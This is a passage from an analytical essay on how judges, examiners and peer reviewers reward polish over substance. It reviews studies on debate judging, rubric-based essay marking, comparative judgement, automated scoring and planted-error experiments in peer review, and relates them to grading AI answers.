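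But judges may still reward delivery in their decisions even when they can reward it separately through speaker points. DebateUS's *What do lay judges vote on?* sorted 45 Public Forum ballots from a New York City league by the reasons the judges gave. Most of the judges were volunteers with little or no debate experience, and trainers had told them to base their decisions on the arguments and reward speaking only through speaker points. The reasons were mainly about whether the motion was right on 23 ballots, the general quality of the argument on 10, and public speaking, such as confidence and eye contact, on the other 12.

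One person did the sorting, and some judges filled in several ballots. The study has no comparison group of judges without speaker points, so it can't show how much the separation helped. It may also undercount votes based on speaking, since a judge won over by a confident voice can sincerely write down an argument as the reason. Still, DebateUS had expected most of the judges to vote on speaking, and they didn't.

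### When nobody answers a claim

Experienced judges keep detailed notes, called the *flow*, on each argument and the replies to it. A team that never replies to an argument has *dropped* it. Debaters disagree about how a judge should treat a dropped argument, especially a bad one.

Some judges, known as "tech" judges, decide on the flow alone. The *General Debate Judge Guide* asks judges to treat a dropped argument as valid even if they disagree with it. The best reason for this approach is that students choose neither their topic nor their side, so a judge who votes on personal belief may punish them for a position they had to defend. It also sensibly leaves opponents to find the errors. Judges must set their expertise aside, as at the World Schools championship, though WDCA lets them mention it in their feedback.

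Bias among judges is a concern. In a podcast from FIRE, a free-speech organisation, the host credits James Fishback, who runs his own debate organisation, with starting a national argument about judges who bring their ideology into school debates. A judge who must accept any argument the other side leaves unanswered has much less room to do this.

A team can benefit from making many weak claims. In policy debate, the negative team gives an eight-minute speech and a five-minute speech, separated only by a cross-examination. One affirmative debater then has five minutes to answer both. If the negative team makes a claim every 30 seconds, it makes 26 claims. At 20 seconds per answer, the affirmative debater can answer only 15, and a strict tech judge accepts the other 11, however weak they are.

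The obvious defence is to talk faster, but the attackers can do that too. Elasky, in *"Debate" is not an activity*, says national-level debaters speak at two or three times normal speed to judges who are experts at following them. Baldwin (2003) was already complaining that many Lincoln-Douglas debaters had become too fast for normal educated listeners to understand.

The debate coach Bryce Piotrowski makes the best case for intervention in *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* (2026). In Piotrowski's example, a team argues without evidence that data centres use so much water that they will destroy the environment and cause extinction, and the other team doesn't respond. A judge might feel obliged to accept this. Piotrowski then shortens the claim step by step to "Data centers → extinction!" Every reasonable judge will at some point stop counting it as an argument, so every judge intervenes,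 and the only question is where to draw the line.

Piotrowski also argues that judges who think they are neutral often help the team that said too little. These judges read the parts of a card that the speaker skipped, or use their own knowledge of the topic to connect sentence fragments. In a speech at a 2026 championship, a team supported a claim about Russian aggression with the words "Increased artillery 17-fold" and didn't explain the connection. A judge who works out the connection supplies part of that team's argument. Piotrowski proposes that judges ignore a claim, even an unanswered one, unless they can explain the claim, the reason for it and its importance back to the debaters without adding any reasoning.

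This is a test of completeness, and Piotrowski says explicitly that the objection to such claims is not that they are false. Other judges go further. DebateDrills' *Tech and Truth* describes the pure "truth" judge, who may reject an argument the other side has conceded simply because it seems false. It rejects both extremes, because pure "tech" judging encourages dishonest arguments and pure "truth" judging gives debaters less reason to answer each other.

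The completeness test seems the better compromise. A team that has to give a reason for every claim can fit fewer claims into its time, so it gains less from speaking fast, and the judge doesn't need an opinion about data centres to notice that a reason is missing. But judges will still disagree about what counts as complete. The test also doesn't catch wrong reasons, so the polished medical answer would pass. A truth judge would reject that answer only if they already knew how to do the calculation.

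Some organisers have judges disclose their preferences instead. In Texas, UIL's *Judge Philosophy Booklet* (2021) shows whether each Lincoln-Douglas judge gives more weight to communication skills, more to the resolution of issues, or equal weight to both. Debaters can then adapt to their judge. This is fair to them, but it does not reduce the influence of presentation, because speakers who know that a judge likes polished delivery will provide it.

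### Lay and expert judges

If expert judges encourage speed and jargon, one remedy is to use judges who can't follow either. *Lay Judge Hints*, from the college league NEDA, invites guest judges from outside debating to use their common sense. This might seem risky, since lay judges could be easier to impress with delivery.

Eric Barnes and Matthew McPartlon compared experienced and lay judges in the Monash Debating Review (2014). They used a university tournament in the British Parliamentary format, so their results may not carry over to American school debate. In each of 20 debates, a panel of three experienced judges and at least one panel of three lay judges ranked the same four teams. The 40 lay judges were staff and strong students who had never taken part in competitive speaking and had about half an hour of instruction. Barnes and McPartlon told them to reject any claim that an ordinary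 educated person would reject, even if no other team had refuted it.

Two rankings of four teams can disagree on the order of up to six pairs, and random rankings would disagree on three on average. The lay and expert panels disagreed on at most one pair in 44% of cases, on two in another 28%, and never on five or six. The two panels' rankings differed slightly less than those of individual experts on the same panel before the experts had talked to each other.

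Barnes and McPartlon take this as a sign that the two groups see debates similarly. But the comparison favors that conclusion, because it sets panels' joint decisions against individuals' first impressions, and a panel's decision should be steadier. Small disagreements also added up. If the lay judges had decided the tournament, two of the four finalists would have finished eighth and ninth.

Before any discussion, experts agreed with one another only a little more than lay judges did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups tended to favour the closing opposition team, which speaks last, and to rank the opening government team low, though the lay judges did so more strongly. Speaking last may be a real advantage, or it may only make a team easier to remember. Adding experts to a panel would reduce this preference but not remove it.

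### Genuine quotations from mistaken sources

The evidence rules work best against invented evidence. NCFCA's *Why Debate Citations Matter* presents a convincing passage with a named source, a date and a direct quotation, then admits that it is all made up. In the passage, a health association warns people to think twice before adopting a dog because research consistently links dog ownership to heart disease. An opponent who asked for the original would expose the invention at once, and software can check quotations in AI debates in the same way.

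But if a real web page had carried that warning, the card would be legitimate, however bad the research behind it. A judge deciding a challenge checks whether the quotation exists and whether the debater has cut it fairly. The judge leaves the debaters to argue over whether the source is right, or even relevant.

Suppose the validation study in the polished medical answer is real and a debater quotes it word for word. If an opponent who knows that the true probability is 9% made a formal allegation, the judge would stop the round, find the quoted figure in the study and award the debate to the team that said 99%.

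## Essay marking: when a rubric fails to protect content

A debate judge who misses an error may hear about it from the other team, but nobody argues against an exam essay, so an examiner who misses an error gives too high a mark. Examination boards therefore depend on their rubrics and the examiners who apply them. Researchers have been measuring how well this works since the 1930s.

### Fifty-three readers and 300 papers

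In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 people grade the same 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, and they had no common standard to follow. They could choose from nine grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven different ones. No paper received fewer than five.

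The median correlation between two readers' grades was .31, so one reader's grades typically predicted only about a tenth (.31²) of the variation in another's.

More than half of the variation was random or came from the tastes of individual readers. To study the rest, Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found a core of agreement about general merit and five "schools of thought". According to Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, the team worked out what each school cared about from the readers' comments, and named the five factors ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. The ideas school was the largest, with 16 of the 53 readers.

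A paper with good ideas and bad spelling could get a high grade from one careful reader and a low grade from another without either making a mistake, because they disagree about what deserves credit. A rubric is supposed to settle this in advance by making spelling worth, for example, a tenth of the marks, even for the reader who cares most about it.

### Training, sample papers and double marking

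Examiners had been trying to control these differences well before 1961. Haswell and Elliot describe a system that the English county of Devon introduced in 1940 for a school entrance examination. Four teachers read each essay quickly and independently and marked it on a 13-point scale, and the examiners averaged the four marks. The teachers had little or no training, and the system relied on averaging to cancel out their differences.

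The University of Chicago took another approach from 1943. Its readers agreed on criteria and a scale, marked the same four or five papers for practice and compared the results. Two readers then marked each examination paper independently. If their marks were far apart, they reread the paper together and agreed on a compromise. Diederich, who worked there at the time, estimated that once readers shared a standard, only one paper in ten or twelve would need a joint rereading. American boards later added written scoring guides and *anchor essays*, sample papers that illustrate each mark.

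The benefit of extra readers follows a standard formula. If *r* is the correlation between two single readings, the reliability of the sum of *k* readings is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The College Board, which runs American college entrance tests, provided a large trial of double marking in December 1963. About 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay, and 145 readers marked them all within a week. Coffman, McConville and Myers (1964), in *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963*, checked a sample of 125 papers. The average reliability was .41 for a single reading and .577 for the sum of two, almost exactly as the formula predicts. On the last day, the reliability of a single reading fell to .26, probably because the readers relaxed as they neared the end. By the formula, two readings at that level are about as reliable as one ordinary reading.

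By the same formula, if the 1961 study's .31 were raised only by adding readers, each paper would need nine of them to reach a reliability of .80. The College Board's .41 is higher, but the papers and readers were different, so the difference can't all be credited to training.

All these figures measure agreement between readers, so a shared liking for fluent prose would raise them. The Chicago procedure has a similar weakness. Readers take a second look at an essay only when their marks differ, so two readers who overrate a fluent essay equally will never discuss it.

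Stephen Wiseman, who became Devon's chief examiner, argued in 1949 that the consistency of a team's marks was "as much a coefficient of validity as of reliability", because it showed the team was applying a standard beyond any one person's taste. Norsworthy's conclusion about ratings of character had the same weakness as Wiseman's argument.

Trying to get markers to agree may push a rubric towards style. Alfie Kohn, a critic of rubrics, has pointed out that markers agree more easily about spelling and organisation than about harder matters. An exam board that keeps the criteria with the highest agreement could end up with a rubric that consistently measures neatness rather than content.

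### A polished essay and a correct one

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested directly whether a rubric protects content. They used a four-part examination question on globalisation, covering its history; its economic, social and political effects; the influence of information technology; and outsourcing and offshoring.

The polished essay came from a teaching website, whose professional authors had written it for another purpose. It described globalisation in broad terms, did not fully answer the question and cited no sources. Rezaei and Lovorn wrote the correct essay themselves. It addressed the four parts in order and cited sources, but they deliberately added 20 spelling and grammar errors, such as "egzisted" and "iconomy".

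More than 300 students each marked one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. Some were education students, most of whom were already new teachers, and the others were mainly business and marketing students. The rubric gave 25 marks each for organisation and clarity, for understanding and synthesis of argument, and for understanding the goals and implications of globalisation. Sources were worth 15 marks and mechanics (spelling, grammar and punctuation) only 10.

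| Raters | Polished essay | Correct essay | Lead of the correct essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, no rubric | 79.6 | 72.8 | −6.8 |
| Education, with rubric | 68.0 | 58.5 | −9.5 |
| Business, no rubric | 67.8 | 73.1 | +5.3 |
| Business, with rubric | 58.4 | 59.2 | +0.8 |

The rubric did not help the correct essay in either group. Education students already gave it lower marks than the other essay, and the rubric widened that gap by 2.7 points. Business students had favored the correct essay by 5.3 points, and the rubric removed nearly all of that lead. Both essays got lower marks with the rubric, but the correct one lost more.

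Some of this could be chance. The paper's test statistics imply that a shift as large as the business students' 4.5 points would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and one as large as the education students' 2.7 points about 11% of the time. The rubric also spread the marks more widely, so the education students' preference for the polished essay hardly changed when measured in standard deviations, from 0.66 to 0.63. The safest reading is that the rubric failed to correct the education students' preference for polish and weakened the business students' preference for content.

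The rubric didn't make markers more consistent either. The standard deviation of the marks for the same essay rose in all four groups, from between 10 and 13 points to about 15.

The marks for each criterion help to explain what went wrong.

| Criterion | Maximum | Polished essay | Correct essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and clarity | 25 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Synthesis of argument | 25 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
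| Goals and implications of globalisation | 25 | 18.2 | 16.1 |
| Sources | 15 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Mechanics | 10 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Total | 100 | 68.2 | 58.8 |

The polished essay scored 9.4 points higher overall. Mechanics accounted for only 2.5 of those points, and most of the other 6.9 came from the three criteria that carried 75 of the 100 marks. The low weight for mechanics limited the direct penalty for bad spelling to 10 marks, but raters also marked down the argument because of the spelling, which is the halo effect again. Some raters explained their low marks by saying that the writer hadn't bothered to check the spelling and so deserved a poor grade.

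The marks for sources are the clearest evidence. Raters gave the polished essay 8.7 out of 15 for sources, although it had none. The correct essay, with references in the text and a list at the end, got 9.3. Raters could see whether an essay cited sources without knowing anything about globalisation, so ignorance of the subject can't explain these marks. At least one rater gave the polished essay 22 out of 15, which suggests that some didn't read the rubric closely.

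The marks for argument are harder to interpret. Rezaei and Lovorn treat the language errors as the correct essay's only fault, but some of its content is odd too. It lists "fewer and fewer European cars on European roads" among the effects of globalisation, and its section on information technology digresses to Pokémon and Sudoku. The polished essay contains a good deal about the effects of globalisation, so a fair marker could give it decent credit under the criterion "goals and implications", a title that doesn't mention the four parts of the question. If the rubric had a separate line for each part, markers would have been much less likely to overlook that the polished essay never discusses outsourcing.

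The design has other weaknesses. The study used only one essay of each kind, and no rater marked both. The researchers did not assign people to groups at random. Everyone marked first without the rubric, so reading the essay a second time may explain part of the fall in marks. The figures for the separate criteria include 287 ratings of the polished essay, although only 156 people marked it with the rubric in the comparison of groups, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Rezaei and Lovorn also point out that good writing and good knowledge usually go together, and that they built an extreme case in which the two did not. They expect this mismatch in classrooms mostly among students writing in a second language.

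Still, the result fits a 1966 experiment by Scannell and Marshall, which Rezaei and Lovorn cite. In that experiment, essays with spelling, grammar and punctuation errors got lower marks even when graders were told to mark content alone. That instruction resembles the World Schools advice to mark content as if reading the speech on paper, so the experiment gives some reason to doubt that such advice is enough.

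### What training adds

Rezaei and Lovorn think one likely reason the rubric failed is that almost none of these raters had practised with it. General knowledge of rubrics doesn't seem to be enough. The education students had learned about rubrics and marking bias, and Rezaei and Lovorn expected them to resist polish better than the business students, but they were the ones who preferred the polished essay.

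In a follow-up, *Assessing the Assessment*, Lovorn and Rezaei (2011) gave 55 teachers a two-hour workshop on building and using rubrics, including the biases that can distort marks. Near the end, 28 of the teachers marked the polished essay and 27 the correct one, using the same rubric as before. The trained teachers marked both essays more consistently than the earlier raters had. This is encouraging, but raters could agree perfectly on a wrong mark, such as 68 for the polished essay.

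The workshop also had the teachers read the essay before they received the rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn's earlier paper cites Tom Lumley's research on language examiners, who tried to follow their rubric but were still heavily influenced by their first impression of the text. It would be useful to know whether markers do better if they read the criteria first and look for each one in turn.

A small study suggests a rubric can move a marker's attention away from grammar errors. Jeong (2015), in *Rubrics in the classroom*, asked five experienced university teachers in Korea to grade 20 short essays by learners of English and explain each grade. Without a rubric, they mentioned grammar more than anything else. Each teacher then regraded five of the essays with a rubric that put ideas and supporting detail ahead of grammar, and 18 of the 25 grades changed. The average grades of the two essays that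 all five teachers regraded rose from 2.4 to 3.4 and from 2.2 to 3.4 on a six-point scale. One teacher said run-on sentences had mattered a lot in the first round, but in the second they seemed easy to fix if the writer had developed the details well.

This result is only suggestive, because the study had five teachers and Jeong both wrote the rubric and interviewed them while they used it. The study also shows a risk, since the rubric drew attention to whatever it named, including a quality that has more to do with style than substance. Jeong had deliberately added an unfamiliar criterion, "author's voice", and one teacher raised an essay from C+ to B+ largely because the writer had a voice.

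Reviews of the wider research are more favourable to rubrics than the globalisation experiment is. A 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, which Rezaei and Lovorn cite, found that rubrics make teachers' marks more reliable. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, concluded that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, judged that the benefits, including more consistent and efficient marking, outweigh the drawbacks.

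These conclusions contradict Rezaei and Lovorn less than they seem to, because their findings about marking mainly concern its consistency. It is also hard to tell which features of a rubric make it effective. In *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking and feedback efficacy*, Ellison (2026) examined 63 studies from universities in 21 countries and tried to classify each rubric by 14 features of its design and use. The studies described their rubrics so unevenly that Ellison could not say whether any design works best in general. Ellison also judged success by students' results and by what students and staff thought of the marking and feedback. A rubric could do well on these measures and still give 8.7 marks for missing sources.

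The effects of training can also wear off. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, an article for language teachers, describes research in which inexperienced raters focused less on the rubric over time and more on things it didn't mention, such as whether a student used note cards or had a memorable thesis statement. This finding and the College Board's bad last day are good reasons to slip papers with known marks into the pile throughout the marking period, since a single check at the start would miss the decline.

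### Comparing essays in pairs

*Comparative judgement* uses no marking scale. Each judge reads pairs of essays and says which essay in each pair is better. A computer combines many judges' choices into a ranking and a score for each essay, much as developers fit a reward model to people's choices between AI answers.

The main attraction is that judges don't have to agree on what a 65 means. Suppose a judge's impression of essay A is

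*q*(A) + *s* + *c* · *p*(A) + error,

where *q* is the essay's real quality, *s* is how generous the judge is, *p* is how polished the essay is and *c* is how much judges like polish. When the judge compares A with B, the difference is

*q*(A) − *q*(B) + *c* · (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) + error.

Comparing two essays corrects for how strict or lenient an examiner is, because that affects both essays equally. It doesn't correct for the examiner's liking for polish, which is the problem Rezaei and Lovorn tested, unless the two essays are equally polished.

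Comparing essays side by side may help with omissions, however. A judge who had both globalisation essays would see that one discusses outsourcing and would almost certainly notice that the other doesn't. The raters in the 2010 experiment each had only one essay, so they had to remember what was missing.

*How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements*, from Cambridge examination researchers, describes pilot exercises in which judges said they mostly compared scripts question by question and relied on the mark scheme's requirements. They seldom mentioned superficial features. But these reports don't rule out the influence of such features, because a judge could be swayed by neat handwriting without noticing.

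*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022), also from Cambridge, reports an experiment, which is a better test than an interview. It identified four features that might sway judges but that the examination doesn't measure: the script's general appearance; its handwriting; its spelling, punctuation and grammar; and whether a candidate left a question blank or answered it wrongly. A mark scheme gives no marks for either a blank or a wrong answer, but a judge may feel that the candidate who wrote something deserves more.

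*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, published by the English examination board AQA, calls the usual justifications for the method incomplete and inconsistent. It rejects some advocates' claim that comparative judgement is inherently valid because quality is whatever a group of experts collectively prefers. The critique seems right, at least for questions with a correct answer, where an organiser who drops judges for disagreeing with the rest may drop the only one who was right.

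In another version of comparative judgement, judges decide which essay is better on one quality at a time. Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut study both this method and overall comparison in *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*, using English texts by young learners. Separate comparisons give a fuller record, as analytic marks do, but they are just as open to the halo effect.

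### Nonsense essays and automated scoring

Computers have marked essays since the 1960s. The earliest system, Project Essay Grade, measured features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Its developer used linear regression to find the combination of features that best predicted human marks, then applied it to new essays. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that later systems such as e-rater and IntelliMetric used many more features of language but worked in a similar way. They agreed well with human markers on the kinds of essay they had learned from, but often less well on others.

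This approach works as long as the features go along with good writing. In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed the writing programme at MIT, worked with a group of students to show that it can fail when they don't. Their program, the BABEL Generator, took up to three keywords and produced grammatical but meaningless essays full of long words. A human reader would have noticed the nonsense in the first sentence, but commercial scoring systems gave the essays high marks because they had the vocabulary and sentence structure that the systems measured.

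Newer scoring systems use large language models, which can follow a written rubric without first learning from thousands of marked essays. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies that compared such models with human markers. The most common measure was *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Disagreements are weighted by the square of their size, so a mark two points off counts four times as much as a mark one point off. Most results were between .30 and .80, with extremes of −.10 and .97.

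In one of the studies, adding sample essays to the instructions raised ChatGPT's agreement with human markers from .14 to .53, and Google's Bard's from −.10 to .32. Without the samples, the models had only a description of the rubric and the score levels. Sample essays apparently help models much as they help people, by showing what the words in the rubric mean in practice.

Most of this evidence concerns models that are long out of date. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, so current models may well agree with human markers more closely than these models did.

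A bigger difficulty in applying the results to factual answers is that 55 of the 65 studies used essays from language learning, where good English is a large part of what the examiner wants to measure. Only seven studies used essays from courses where students had to show knowledge of a subject. In one of these, GPT-4 marked physics essays with a detailed rubric and achieved the highest correlation in the collection, .91. That result is promising, but it comes from only one study.

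Agreement with human markers is also a poor test of an automated system if the markers reward polish. A system that perfectly reproduced the education students' marks would give the polished globalisation essay 9.5 points more than the correct one.

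## Peer review: planted errors, padded reviews and separate scores

A student who marks an essay on globalisation may not know enough to judge it. Scientific journals and conferences try to avoid this by sending each paper to specialists, called *peer reviewers*, who advise the editors whether to publish it. Reviewers usually have weeks to read a paper, and finding its faults is a large part of their job. If they still miss errors or reward padding, a grader with a few minutes and no specialist knowledge will probably do worse.

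### Errors planted in papers

Researchers can test reviewers by putting errors into a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the medical journal BMJ and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found a median of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

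The BMJ later ran a larger trial to see whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) took three published reports of clinical trials, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. About 600 reviewers took part, knowing that the papers were part of a study. On the first paper, before any training, they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29% (Schroter, Black and colleagues, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008).

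Some errors were much easier to spot than others. Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, and were more likely to miss errors about the study's context. This limits how much extra reviewers can help. If a reviewer had a 29% chance of finding each error, three independent reviewers would together find 64% of them (1 − 0.71³). If the chance were instead 50% for half the errors and 8% for the rest, the average would still be 29%, but three reviewers would find 88% of the easy errors and 22% of the hard ones, or 55% overall.

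The reviewers were better at judging the paper than at finding its errors. Of those who went on to review a second paper, 70% had correctly recommended rejecting the first. One serious error is enough to reject a paper, and Schroter and colleagues think some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject it. A judge who only has to accept or reject can be right without finding every fault. But the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had found fewer errors, and some of them probably made the wrong decision because they had missed the serious ones.

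After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a training package to work through at home, and a third had no training. The table gives the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group then found.

| | No training | Workshop | Training at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

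On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more of the nine planted errors than untrained reviewers did. The gap was smaller on the third paper, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well each reviewer had done at the start. Yet about four in five trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

Training also made reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92% of those who trained at home and 84% of those who attended the workshop recommended rejection, against 76% of the others. All three papers in the trial deserved rejection, so the higher rates could reflect better judgement or just a greater tendency to reject any paper.

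*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pooled this trial with three from an emergency-medicine journal. Training had no clear effect on review quality across the 616 reviewers. But the trials gave quite different results and tested short courses, feedback and mentoring, so a longer course might still help.

Reviewers outside medicine also miss planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. GPT-4, an AI model now long out of date, could find certain flaws of this kind.

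### What a checklist adds

A checklist made a much bigger difference than training, at least for one narrow task. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each completed a short online course, then spent up to half an hour on one real manuscript. They used an online tool to check whether the manuscript included the required details on eight topics, such as how the researchers had randomised patients and whether they had reported harms. They also checked whether the paper's main outcome was the one registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared their answers with those of experienced researchers who regularly assess trials.

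The beginners with the checklist caught 86% of the incompletely reported topics, while the journals' own reviewers had caught 20% when all the reviews of a manuscript were combined. The beginners caught 61% of switches in the main outcome, and the reviewers 11%. Such a switch is serious because researchers can measure many outcomes and then feature whichever one came out well.

The checklist also produced more false alarms. The beginners wrongly flagged 39% of complete topics, compared with 23% for the usual reviewers. The tool's scoring rule probably contributed, because it counted a whole topic as incomplete if one detail was marked missing. If a topic has five details and a reviewer wrongly marks each one as missing 10% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

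The comparison somewhat overstates the checklist's benefit. Nobody had told the journals' reviewers to comment on all nine points, and the researchers counted silence as a failure to notice, so a reviewer who saw that a detail was missing but thought it unimportant would have lost credit. Even so, a beginner who has to look for a particular item is apparently much more likely to notice that it is missing.

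The tool measured whether information was present, which is much easier to judge than whether the study was any good. A manuscript could describe a badly flawed method of randomisation in full and pass.

### Padded reviews

Editors and conference organisers also have to judge the reviews, for instance to give awards to good reviewers. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether these judgments reward length. They chose ten reviews of ten papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and wrote a longer version of each with no new content. They repeated the summary in other sections, turned the headings into introductory sentences, wrote out the multiple-choice answers in words and copied in the paper's abstract, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

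The 458 raters were reviewers and senior reviewers who knew the general subject but hadn't handled these papers. Each saw the paper and one review, chosen at random from the original and the padded version. On a scale from 1 to 7, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. If we pick one rating of each version at random and split ties evenly, the padded version scores higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% if length had no effect.

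The raters also scored four separate criteria from −2 to 2, and padding raised all of them.

| Criterion | Gain from padding |
|---|---|
| Covers everything a review should | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| Supports its judgments | 0.31 |
| Understands the paper | 0.25 |

Repeating a review's judgments doesn't support them any better, and copying an abstract takes no understanding of it. The extra length might still make a review seem to cover more, so some of the gain looks like a halo effect. Every rater used the same form, so the experiment can't show whether the four criteria reduced the overall effect of padding.

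This evidence is unusually clean because only the padding differed between the two groups. However, it comes from only ten reviews, and the raters were volunteers whose ratings had no consequences. If the ratings had mattered more, the raters might have read more carefully, but reviewers would also have had more reason to pad. Ratings of AI answers show similar biases towards length.

Goldberg and colleagues also collected more than 24,000 ratings of ordinary reviews from the conference, some of them from the papers' own authors. Authors strongly preferred reviews that recommended acceptance. To check whether these reviews were simply better, the researchers compared pairs of reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and that other raters had scored within a point of each other. The author still rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher out of 7, two and a half times the effect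 of padding.

When two people rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. To find out why, Goldberg and colleagues split each rating into the review's quality, the rater's general strictness and everything else. With the variance of quality set to 1, strictness had a variance of about 0.44 among outside raters and the remainder had a variance of 1.47. Quality therefore accounts for 1/(1 + 0.44 + 1.47), or about a third, of the variation in single ratings. That share may be too high, because the model would count a preference for long reviews as quality if all the raters shared it.

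There is some evidence that ratings of reviews also reflect how well the reviews identify errors. In an earlier study that Goldberg and colleagues describe, researchers sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with known flaws and asked editors to rate the reviews. The editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the flaws.

### An irrelevant equation

Any reader could recognise padding as repetition, but in *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) added mathematics that many readers couldn't evaluate. Two hundred Americans with postgraduate degrees, recruited online, read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among Torres Strait islanders and one about how a criminal record affects the search for work. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted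 from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract had anything to do with sequential effects.

Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher than the other one. People with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and those with other degrees, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. The 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

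General research experience didn't help. People who had read more than a hundred research reports were at least as susceptible as those who had read between ten and a hundred. Subject knowledge probably matters more, although Eriksson didn't test this directly and the groups may have differed in other ways. Eriksson cites an experiment with a similar pattern, in which adding irrelevant neuroscience to psychological explanations made them more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

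The average effect is modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants saw only an abstract, so they might reasonably have taken the equation as a sign that the full paper contained more work. But a grader of AI answers is often in the same position, and the validation study in the polished medical answer could impress them in the same way.

### Soundness and excitement

Reviewers usually have to judge both whether a paper is right and whether it is important or new. If they give one overall recommendation, an exciting idea can make up for weak evidence. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, has tried to separate the two judgments.

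In the ACL 2017 reviews collected in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018), the correlation between a paper's soundness score and its overall recommendation was 0.01, which is practically zero. Reviewers may have ignored soundness, or they may have given nearly every paper a similar score for it. The figure may also be a fluke of one small collection, since it covers only reviews that people had agreed to share, and *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) reports different correlations for the 2018 conference.

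In 2023 the ACL organisers replaced the overall recommendation with separate scores for soundness and excitement. According to the chairs' report (ACL, 2023), they wanted to accept every sound paper at least to *Findings*, a companion publication, and to keep the limited main conference places for exciting work. Soundness was meant to be a *gate*, a criterion that a paper must pass before any other counts. The chairs also hoped to make authors' replies more useful, since an author can show that a reviewer has misread an experiment but can't argue a reviewer into being excited.

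The reform didn't make reviewers more consistent overall. The summary for ACL (2023) reports agreement of about 0.3 on the new scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on the old recommendation had been about the same at two recent conferences. Reviewers gave identical scores more often for soundness than for excitement, but soundness had five possible scores and excitement had nine, so random choices would match 20% of the time for soundness and 11% for excitement.

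It is also unclear whether the scores worked as the chairs intended. In a statistical model of the decisions, one extra point for soundness roughly doubled a paper's odds of getting into either *Findings* or the main conference instead of being rejected. An extra point for excitement multiplied the odds for *Findings* by 1.84 but those for the main conference by only 1.03. The chairs found this counter-intuitive, since excitement was meant to matter most for the main conference. However, the 1.03 is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 0.5 to more than 2. The model also controls for the senior reviewers' recommendations, so it leaves out any influence that excitement had through them.

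The wording may be part of the trouble. The soundness question on ACL's form still asked whether the paper should be accepted to any of the conference's venues, although reviewers were told to leave novelty and excitement aside. The chairs later recommended changes to make the question look less like the old overall score.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for ACL's conferences year-round, now asks reviewers to rate soundness and excitement and give an overall assessment. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reproduces the ACL Rolling Review definition of soundness, which covers whether a paper clearly states its claims and supports them adequately. The lowest soundness score also applies to papers that aren't relevant to ACL. A reviewer could therefore mark down a correct paper for being unclear or off-topic, and a fluent paper has an advantage on a score meant to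 measure only substance.

### Two committees for one paper

Separate scores were partly an attempt to make decisions less random. NeurIPS measured that randomness in 2014 and 2021 by sending a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the papers. As in 2014, about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process.

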